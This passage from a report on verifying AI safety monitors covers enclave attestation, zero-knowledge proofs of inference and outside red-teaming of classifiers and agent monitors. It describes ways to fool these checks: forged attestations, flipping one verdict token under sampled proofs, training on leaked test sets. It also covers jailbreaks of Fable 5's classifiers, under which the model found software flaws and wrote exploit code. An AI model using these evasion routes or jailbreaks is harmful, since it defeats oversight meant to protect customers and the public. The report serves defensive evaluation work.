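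Later in 2025, another attack, TEE.fail, used a home-made device placed between the processor and its memory to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD server chips, including in some cases the keys that sign attestations. The equipment cost less than $1,000. Someone with a signing key can forge an attestation for a program that never ran in an enclave. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent attacks that require physical access. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, reports that NVIDIA likewise excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the H100's declared protection.

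That exclusion matters here because the party with physical access may be the one under test. A provider that runs enclaves in its own data centre could, with enough skill, forge the statement that its monitor passed. If the tester owns the machine, the tester might copy the monitor. Both sides are safer if the enclave runs in a data centre that neither controls, although they then have to trust its operator.

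Attestations also identify the enclave's software, so a buyer can reject results from a version with a known flaw. This helps against flaws that an update can fix, but much less against a device attached to the memory. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several makers, so that readers can rely on whichever they trust. But one broken enclave would be enough to expose the monitor's weights and the secret cases.

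*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI systems in use. Commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but Ansari considers them ready only when the company running the system cooperates and its users have limited skills. None of the 20 was adequate against a company with the resources of a state. An attestation about a monitor is therefore good evidence that the provider has not been careless or cheated in ordinary ways, but weaker evidence if the provider is prepared to attack its own hardware.

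### Proving a test result mathematically

A 2021 system called zkCNN could prove the predictions and accuracy of one type of neural network without revealing its weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, extended the idea to almost any type of model. They wanted to stop providers from inventing their models' answers. In their method, the provider first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, which commits it to one model. Software then converts the model into a long list of arithmetic steps and creates two keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them.

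The provider runs each test case through the model as usual, then produces a proof that a model with the published fingerprint gives this answer to this input. Anyone with the checking key can verify the proof without seeing the weights. Once every proof passes, they can calculate the detection rate by counting how many of the harmful test cases the model flagged.

Someone can check a huge calculation without repeating it. Much of the work in a neural network consists of adding up products, and many proof systems check such sums with the sumcheck protocol, which *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) explains. Suppose the provider claims that the values of a polynomial h with m variables add up to H over every combination of 0s and 1s for its variables, a sum of 2ᵐ terms.

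The provider first sums h over every variable except one and sends the checker the result, a polynomial q₁ in the remaining variable. The checker confirms that q₁(0) + q₁(1) = H, picks a random number r₁, and asks the provider to prove the value of q₁(r₁), which is a sum over one fewer variable. After m rounds, only one value of h is left to check, and the provider's commitment fixes that value. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

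If H is wrong, the provider has to send a false polynomial at some stage to keep the sums consistent. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so checking at a random number from a very large range almost always exposes the false one. In practice, the provider's software derives the random numbers from a fingerprint of the messages so far, so no live exchange is needed and anyone can check the finished proof later.

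South and colleagues describe several ways to publish the results. The provider can release all the individual proofs, which lets readers work out any statistic they like, such as the detection rate for one type of attack. For a monitor, this would also show attackers which cases got through. The provider can instead combine the proofs into a further proof that reveals only the final score, but this takes more computing, and someone has to check the code that calculates the score.

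Zero-knowledge proofs protect the provider's secrets much better than the tester's. The provider has to run its monitor on the test cases to make the proofs, so it sees every case. Wang (2026) states that *NanoZK*, a system that proves a model's computation layer by layer, doesn't hide inputs from the provider. To reuse a secret test set, a tester needs either an enclave or a provider willing to hand over its monitor.

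### How long the proofs take

Early proofs were practical only for tiny models. South and colleagues needed about 46 minutes and a 219-gigabyte proving key to prove one step of a language model with 250,000 parameters (weights). Current commercial models have many thousands of times more parameters. Checking the finished proof took less than three seconds.

Proofs have since become much faster. The table compares five systems, which ran on different hardware and proved different amounts of work.

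| System | Model and number of parameters | Work proved | Time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZKL, used by South and colleagues (2024) | nanoGPT, 250,000 | One token | 2,781 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion | One pass through the model | About 388 seconds | Yes |
| zkGPT, measured in 2026 | GPT-2, 124 million | 64 tokens | 147.7 seconds | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
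| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average | Yes |

The figure for zkLLM comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). As a rough estimate, if proving each verdict of a monitor with 7 billion parameters takes 388 seconds, proving 299 cases would take about 32 hours on one machine. That is slow but workable for a test that a provider runs a few times a year. Checking a very low false alarm rate could take 30,000 harmless cases, which would occupy the same machine for about 135 days.

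The newest systems have made that estimate out of date. Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026. The company's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes proofs that a reply came from a model to which the provider has committed. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a competing system, reports that FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100 chip. At that speed, 299 cases of 1,024 tokens each would take about 46 minutes, and 30,000 cases a little over three days.

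By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token of the reply, the model's most probable next token. That is enough for a monitor that answers with a single "yes" or "no", though it would be a serious limitation for a chatbot. The limit of 1,024 tokens is a bigger problem for monitors such as auto mode, since an agent's session can easily be longer. Sable accepts up to 16,384 tokens and proves the whole reply, so it would also suit a monitor that writes out its reasoning before answering.

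Proving every live decision is a much larger task than proving a test. For a monitor that makes a million decisions a day, zkLLM would need about 4,500 machines running constantly. FlashProve would need about 107 chips, whereas running the monitor itself would take one or two. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the extra computing at 70 to 95 times the normal amount. FlashProve reaches its speed by proving 24 inputs together, which takes nearly four minutes, too long for an agent to wait for permission to run a command. South and colleagues suggest that the provider return the answer at once and supply the proof later. The proof could then show whether the right monitor made the decision, but not in time to prevent harm.

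Sable is fast partly because it lets each proof reveal a little about the model's internal calculations. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, and a test with 30,000 harmless cases would exceed that number. Solberg therefore recommends the current version for models whose weights are already public.

Sable and FlashProve also replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because they need an exact result to prove. Ordinary AI software uses rounded decimal numbers, and the result can depend on the order in which the chip adds them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model gave 80 different outputs to the same input over 1,000 runs, with no deliberate randomness. Sable's whole-number version picked the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version disagreed with the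 original on 6.8% of tokens in one set of text and 9.4% in another.

A clear-cut verdict is probably less likely to change than an ordinary word in a sentence, where several choices may be equally good. But the proved detection rate applies only to the whole-number version, so the proof doesn't cover customers who get the original. The provider could avoid this by serving everyone the whole-number version. Solberg reports that Sable's whole-number version runs about as fast as a standard compressed model when serving one user at a time, and at 79% of that model's speed when serving 32.

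### Cheaper proofs and what they give up

Several groups have made verification faster by checking only part of the calculation. In Anchuri and colleagues' method, the provider commits to every intermediate value in the model. A checker then traces a random path from the answer back to the input, confirming at each point that the value follows from the committed weights and the values before it. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes.

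The method works well against a provider that substitutes a different model. In the experiments, the internal values of two closely related versions of Llama 2 differed measurably on every path. The method is much weaker against a provider that deliberately alters a few values. If a layer has 4,096 values and the provider changes one, a random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of crossing it, so the checker would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of finding the change. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of forging the values, including swapping the most and least likely answers, and all left detectable traces. They acknowledge that better attacks may exist. Their method also reveals some weights and internal values, which a closed provider may not accept.

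Another approach is to prove only some of a model's layers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested this on models as large as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, though the result for the largest comes from a single run. If a provider tampers with one of 80 layers and the proof covers eight chosen at random, the chance of catching the tampering is one in ten. The provider has to commit to all its values before anyone draws the layers, and the draw has to use randomness the provider can't influence. Otherwise the provider could keep adjusting the commitment until the draw missed the bad layer.

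Wang suggests checking the layers where an error would affect the output most. For GPT-2, the most sensitive half of the layers accounted for 65% of the total sensitivity, compared with 54% for a random half. Partial checking works only if the provider can't predict which layers will be checked, and Wang says a full guarantee still requires checking every layer.

Song's FlashProve-Next, also from November 2026, is meant to avoid the need for a whole-number version of the model. The provider runs its normal model and commits to the weights, number formats and hidden instructions. After each reply, its software proves that a random sample of the calculations is correct to within the rounding error that hardware normally produces. Covering the hidden instructions is particularly useful for a monitor, since changing them can affect its verdicts as much as changing the weights can.

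At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch large savings, such as switching to a cheaper model. Tightening both limits to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and make the cost about 6.6 times as high.

Those limits suit a chatbot better than a monitor that reasons before it decides. Suppose such a monitor writes 200 words and ends with "allow". A provider that changed only the last word to "deny" would alter 0.5% of the reply but reverse the result. Song acknowledges that the method isn't guaranteed to catch such small changes. The prototype is also still slow, taking 450 seconds on a graphics chip to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

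DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, checks a provider's replies without using proofs. The provider and the checker use the same random seed, and the checker reruns the reply on a trusted copy of the model. More than 98% of tokens match when the provider is honest, and the method reliably detected a heavily compressed model within 300 tokens. A version that also compares fingerprints of the model's internal values needed only two tokens. The provider does almost no extra work, but someone else must hold a copy of the monitor. The neutral party in an escrow arrangement could hold that copy if the provider agreed.

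### Linking the tested monitor to the one in use

An enclave can attach a signed statement to every answer, directly linking that answer to the tested version. For zero-knowledge proofs, South and colleagues suggest reducing the computation by having customers challenge particular decisions. The provider then has to prove that the monitor with the published fingerprint gives the same answer to the same input. If customers choose their challenges at random, the provider can't know in advance which decisions it will have to prove.

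A challenge catches a substitute monitor only when the substitute and the real monitor give different verdicts. Suppose a provider sends a quarter of its traffic to a cheaper monitor that gives a different verdict 4% of the time. Only 1% of all decisions would then fail a challenge, so customers would need about 300 random challenges to have a 95% chance of catching the provider. They can catch it with fewer by challenging suspicious decisions, such as a dangerous action that the monitor allowed. On the other 99% of decisions, the provider could run the real monitor after the challenge and prove the answer honestly, but customers lose nothing there because they received the same verdict the real monitor gives.

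Routine updates complicate both methods. Any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, even if the monitor's behaviour barely changes, so the old test result no longer applies. The provider then has to repeat the test in an enclave or produce a new set of proofs. But customers who check the fingerprints will notice if the provider replaces the monitor.

### What stays outside the seal

Neither method shows that the test was good. An enclave would sign a detection rate of 100% even if any monitor could catch the test cases or the cases had the wrong labels. South and colleagues say that such a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Someone still has to choose representative cases, label them carefully and let others check the labels.

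A monitor with a matching fingerprint could still recognise its test, as Tencent's products did. A provider could train a monitor on a leaked test set, then prove that customers use the same monitor. Testing the monitor on new cases would reveal this, but attestation wouldn't.

The guarantee also covers only what is inside the sealed program. If that is just the weights, the provider can later change the written instructions or the threshold without changing the fingerprint. Even if the program includes all three, ordinary software outside it usually decides which actions reach the monitor and what happens after it answers. A proof of auto mode's verdicts would not cover the file edits that never reach the monitor, and a proof about the judging model alone would not cover Claude Code's rule for handling missing answers.

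Inputs can go missing in the same way. If a text-only monitor receives a placeholder instead of an image, a proof confirms only that it processed the placeholder correctly. A customer therefore needs the signed statement to cover both the original request and what the monitor received. A separate classifier that screens a chatbot's replies also needs its own commitment because, as Song notes, a proof about the chatbot doesn't cover it.

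If staff review what a monitor flags, the product's real performance also depends on how many of them are working, how long they take and how often they overrule the monitor. No enclave or proof can establish these facts, so a tester has to look at the review records or send test cases through the whole process and check the results.

The sealed part should therefore include as much of the configuration as possible, and the published statement should list anything left outside it. For an agent's gate, the sealed part should include the instructions, the threshold, both passes if there are two, and the rules for routing and for handling missing answers. The software that decides when to call the gate may still run on the user's own computer, where a tester can inspect or test it directly.

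### What vendors actually offer

Enclaves are already on sale. Amazon offers Nitro Enclaves, Intel and AMD sell processors that can seal a whole virtual machine, and NVIDIA supports enclaves on its H100 and newer Blackwell chips. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, May 2026), an informal online survey, calls NVIDIA's chips the practical route for AI models. It also lists Modelwrap, a Tinfoil product that ties a fingerprint of a model's weights to the enclave running it. Modelwrap is close to what a buyer of a monitor needs, but the buyer would still have to arrange a test of the same weights.

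Cryptographic proofs are at an earlier stage. The software for EZKL, Sable and FlashProve is public, so a provider with enough expertise could try it now. Anthropic demonstrated FlashProve on one of Meta's openly available models, not on Claude. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) describes the release as "intermediate progress". Commercial claims need some caution. When the start-up Attestable launched a proof service in August 2026, noze found no public material that would let outsiders rerun Attestable's benchmarks, and Attestable hadn't said which proof system it used.

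No major provider of a closed monitor appears to publish a detection rate backed by an enclave or a proof. A buyer who wants one today could rent an enclave and run an openly available monitor such as Llama Guard in it. For a closed monitor, the buyer would have to persuade the provider to run it in an enclave. That is probably a more realistic request for now than a cryptographic proof, since an enclave costs less to run, can keep the test cases secret and doesn't require a whole-number version of the monitor.

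## Access for outside red teams

Enclaves and proofs can show how often a monitor fails on a fixed set of cases. Attackers write their own cases, and when one attempt fails they change it and try again. A red team does the same with permission, so it can measure how much work it takes to find a failure.

### Why a high detection rate and a quick failure can both be true

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports both kinds of test on one type of monitor, a set of classifiers that screen users' questions and the model's answers. In the automated test, Anthropic sent 10,000 generated prompts designed to draw out forbidden answers. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Anthropic then let the public spend a week attacking the system to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight in the first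 five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of the four had a *universal jailbreak*, a single approach that works across a range of forbidden requests.

The 4.4% didn't measure how long that would take. An automated test counts each prompt once, but an attacker can reuse one that works, so a failure that makes up a tiny share of a test set can account for most of the harm. Attackers also get many tries. If a monitor catches 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has an even chance of getting through within 69 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, so a careless attacker who repeats ideas that the monitor already blocks may need more, and a skilled one who learns from each block may need fewer.

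The contrast was sharper for Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic released in June 2026 behind classifiers that divert cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, the safeguards blocked 100% of offensive hacking tasks in tests that made no attempt to evade them. UK AISI tested the launch version and, within a few hours, developed a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days it had extended the jailbreak to multi-step actions, although it never completed a long attack. The 100% figure is reassuring about casual misuse, but UK AISI's results are more relevant to a company worried about professional criminals.

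### What "nothing found" is worth

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 concludes that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". How much readers should believe such a claim depends on how hard people tried to break the safeguards. Anthropic has published how much effort went into several of its red-team results, including those in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes a successor to the 2025 system.

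| Target | Participants | Effort | Outcome | Universal jailbreaks could be as common as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype classifiers, bounty | 183 | Over 3,000 hours | None universal | One per 1,000 hours |
| Improved classifiers, public demo | 339 | About 3,700 hours | One universal, one borderline | One per 780 hours |
| Next-generation classifiers | Not stated | Over 1,700 hours | None universal, one high-risk weakness | One per 570 hours |
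| Fable 5, public bounty | Not stated | About 1,000 hours | None universal, two for specific tasks | One per 330 hours |

The last column applies the 3/n rule to hours instead of cases (with one find, the 3 becomes 4.7). If people find nothing in 1,000 hours, others of similar skill might still find something every 333 hours on average. Ten attackers working full time would put in 333 hours in less than a week.

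The difference between the first two rows is weak evidence that the prototype was stronger. If the true rate were one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour search would find none 44% of the time. The demo was also in some ways easier to beat than a live service, because an automated grader gave participants immediate feedback and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Anthropic added cash prizes on the third day, which may have attracted more skilled people before the successes on days six and seven, though the timing could be a coincidence.

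An hour of testing by one red team isn't equivalent to an hour by another. The security company 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying and failing to get ransomware from a model behind Fable 5's safeguards, while UK AISI found its first jailbreak in a fraction of that time. The two teams had different goals, so this doesn't show which was better, but it does show that 20 hours without a finding means little by itself. UK AISI, which had a short testing window and had to adapt its methods to a new setting, said the time it took was not a measure of how robust the safeguards were.

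Measuring weaknesses per attempt is worse, because adding weak attempts lowers the rate. The next-generation classifiers had one high-risk weakness in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand. A thousand people pasting in old, well-known attacks would lower that figure without testing the monitor any harder.

Reporting how long each tester took to first succeed would be more informative. Suppose ten testers of similar skill get 40 hours each, and three succeed, after 6, 15 and 31 hours. Then 30% broke the monitor within 40 hours, and the other seven would have needed longer. That 30% estimates the chance that a tester of this skill breaks the monitor within 40 hours, although with only ten testers its Wilson interval runs from 11% to 60%.

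### Four forms of access

A red team can attack a monitor through the public product, through a bounty programme, in a campaign agreed with the provider, or while working inside the company.

| Form of access | What it can support | What it costs | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | That a failure exists in the product customers use | Ordinary usage fees, and perhaps the account | The tester, at some legal risk |
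| Bounty programme | How much effort outsiders needed to find the failures the prize covers | Prizes for successes, plus staff to review submissions | Usually the provider, through confidentiality terms |
| Contracted campaign | How the monitor holds up against a known team with stated access and effort, and whether fixes work | Days or weeks of specialists' time | Whoever the contract names |
| Researcher inside the company | Weaknesses in the monitor together with the systems around it | Weeks of expert time, vetting and help from staff | The provider and the researcher's employer, by agreement |

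*In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) argues that these forms of testing complement each other. A company's own testers have the deepest access, but a product with a billion users has more kinds of flaws than any one team can look for, including flaws in languages the team may not speak. Members of the public can supply the missing expertise and are the testers most independent of the provider.

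Bounties buy many hours of red teaming for little money. Anthropic paid the four winners of its 2025 demo $55,000 in total, and participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, so each hour cost about $15. Hiring specialists for the same number of hours at $150 an hour would have cost $555,000, but they would probably have wasted fewer of those hours, and the company could have told them where to look.

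Inside access is rarer, but in 2026 METR staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents and later three weeks testing OpenAI's. They found new weaknesses both times.

### Apollo Research's campaign against auto mode

Apollo Research spent several years testing AI models before their release and has now started testing monitors. Its *Red-teaming auto mode* (July 2026) describes a pilot campaign against auto mode. Apollo treated the monitor as a black box and used three kinds of test.

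Apollo inserted failures of varying severity into real coding sessions. Since the rest of each session is genuine, this is a fairly realistic way to learn how serious an action has to be before the monitor reacts. Apollo also ran fixed benchmarks for monitors, such as MonitoringBench. These make it easy to compare monitors, but a provider may have trained on the test cases.

Apollo calls the third kind "dynamic off-policy control red-teaming". Control research is about how to stay safe even if an agent works against its user. Usually, "off-policy" means that the testers supply the harmful actions instead of waiting for the agent to choose them, and "dynamic" means that they adapt to the monitor's responses. This kind comes closest of the three to measuring how hard a failure is to find.

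Apollo found several areas for improvement and made recommendations, which Anthropic implemented. Most of what Apollo published, though, concerns four questions about how to design such a monitor. The answers also matter to testers because they affect what counts as a miss.

The first is when to intervene. A monitor can block a risky change as soon as the agent makes it, or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Blocking early interrupts more harmless work, and waiting leaves fewer chances to stop the harm. A tester therefore has to decide in advance where each case ends, because a change that the monitor allows may still meet a block later on. (The file edits in Ji and colleagues' stress test had no later step, since the edit itself did the damage.)

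Apollo also asks what it means for a user to authorise an action. On a task that runs for days, asking the user again interrupts the work, but not asking means relying on an instruction that the user may have given before the question arose. Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic had examined earlier came from misread permission, so this is probably where there is the most room for improvement. A related question is where information may safely go. To answer it, the monitor has to tell public destinations from private ones and secret data from merely confidential data.

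How much the monitor should see is still an open question. More context improves its judgments, but makes it slower and more expensive to run and gives an attacker more places to hide instructions.

Apollo published no detection rate and no count of attacks or hours. A reader can conclude that capable outsiders found weaknesses and that Anthropic acted on them, but cannot tell how hard the weaknesses were to find or how many are left. The only available figure is the 7% miss rate that Anthropic reported for a strengthened version of the monitor on Apollo's attacks. If Anthropic used those attacks to strengthen the monitor, that version would probably miss a larger share of new attacks.

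Apollo intends to repeat such campaigns. It expects to do so when a company releases a new monitor version or when the monitored models become riskier, because companies update the two separately. A repeat would be most useful if Apollo both reran the old attacks and spent a fixed number of hours looking for new ones, because readers could then compare the effort needed each time. Apollo also says it will use what it learns to develop Watcher, the monitor it sells, so the companies it tests may also be its competitors.

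### Disagreement over what counts as a failure

Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model.

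Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although it expected someone would eventually find one. Anthropic later found that much weaker models could identify the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Both sides accepted that something had got through. They had no agreed way to decide how serious it was, so Anthropic drafted a severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores:

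- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could discover or obtain it

The last two grade a failure partly on how hard it is to find and use, which a detection rate can't do. But a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets 0 overall, whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is right, that finding would probably score at or near 0, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that gives that result. The scale also measures danger to the world, not the monitor's accuracy. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files and its monitor allows it, no attacker has gained a new ability, but the monitor has missed what the customer bought it to catch.

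Outsiders have trouble establishing even which safeguard failed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a well-known hacker, Pliny the Liberator, posted screenshots soon after launch as proof of a jailbreak. Anthropic answered that he had only persuaded the model not to refuse and had not defeated the separate classifiers. It added that some of the outputs came from a different model and the rest contained only public information. Readers of the screenshots could hardly check these claims, though they may all be true. A tester with access to the classifiers' decisions could have quickly determined whether they had been defeated.

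In June, Anthropic claimed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, the top level of the new scale. The two claims aren't equivalent, because a universal jailbreak that took months of specialist work to find would score 0 for discoverability and might not count as critical.

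### Fixes that cover only the reported case

Before restoring Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic says US government testers examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong, but it gives no figures from their tests.

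The 99% detection rate is for one known attack, so it is good evidence that the repair worked but very little evidence about similar attacks. A tester can check for a narrow fix by holding some findings back. Suppose a red team finds 20 related failures and reports ten. If the updated monitor blocks all ten reported cases but only four of the others, the provider has patched the examples but not the underlying weakness. The tester should hand over the remaining ten soon afterwards, since customers are exposed in the meantime.

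The tester also has to rerun a set of harmless cases, because a provider can close a gap by blocking all similar requests, including harmless ones. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier for Fable 5 blocks more harmless requests, but didn't say how many more.

### Narrow prizes and secret findings

A bounty gives evidence only about the failures it pays for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered a main prize of $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all five of OpenAI's biology questions. In July 2026, OpenAI turned this into a continuing private programme and doubled the prize to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks on weapons topics, against classifiers the company hadn't yet released. None of these prizes covers an agent's ordinary mistakes. Someone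 who finds a failure narrower than a universal jailbreak may get a smaller award or nothing, and so has less reason to report it.

OpenAI's participants must also sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. There is a good reason to keep successful attacks secret, particularly in biology, but it doesn't apply to the number of participants, the hours they spent or whether anybody won. Anthropic has published such figures without obvious harm. OpenAI announced the new programme without giving results from the earlier one.

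Secrecy also lets a provider choose which results to publish. If a provider runs five bounties and each has a 60% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, there is a 92% chance that at least one finds none. A provider that publishes only that result badly misleads its customers, even though the result is true. If a provider announces every programme before it starts, as OpenAI did with these, outsiders can at least notice when no result follows.

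### The researcher's legal position

Researchers who attack a monitor without an invitation may be breaking its terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven leading AI developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. Their terms prohibited much safety research, which left testers open to bans or legal action. Companies had also suspended researchers who reported flaws. More than a year earlier, several leading companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

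The threat affects what people choose to study, even if companies rarely carry it out. The talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* describes researchers who fear losing their accounts and their chances of a job at the companies they test. Longpre adds that people who find a flaw tend to keep quiet, email a single company or post it on social media. Keeping quiet or emailing one company can leave other companies unaware that they have the same flaw, and posting it may alert attackers before anyone has fixed it.

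Conventional security researchers have better legal protection than outside AI red teams. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). Getting a monitor to approve something harmful may involve no break-in at all, so rules written for hacking don't fit it well.

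More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a *safe harbour*, a company's promise not to punish people who test its systems in good faith. HackerOne (2026) released a standard version in January. Companies that adopt it agree to refrain from legal action over good-faith AI research, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support the researcher if someone else brings a claim. Adoption is voluntary, and the promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. This could leave a gap for monitors, because many providers build theirs on another company's model. A tester could have the monitor provider's permission and still lose an account with the company that supplies the model.

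Companies now allow more outside testing in some areas. Anthropic launched a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 when it restored the model, and OpenAI now has a bounty for safety problems as well as one for security problems. Permission still depends heavily on the company. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty and asks people to report them by email, and it reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher is acting in good faith. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing. OpenAI commissions the work done by its network of outside red-teamers, and some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year.

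A tester who plans to attack a commercial monitor should get written permission that names the accounts, topics and dates, and that covers any other company whose model the monitor uses. The permission should also include the right to publish the number of testers, the hours they spent and the outcome, since a provider is more likely to agree to this before it knows the result.
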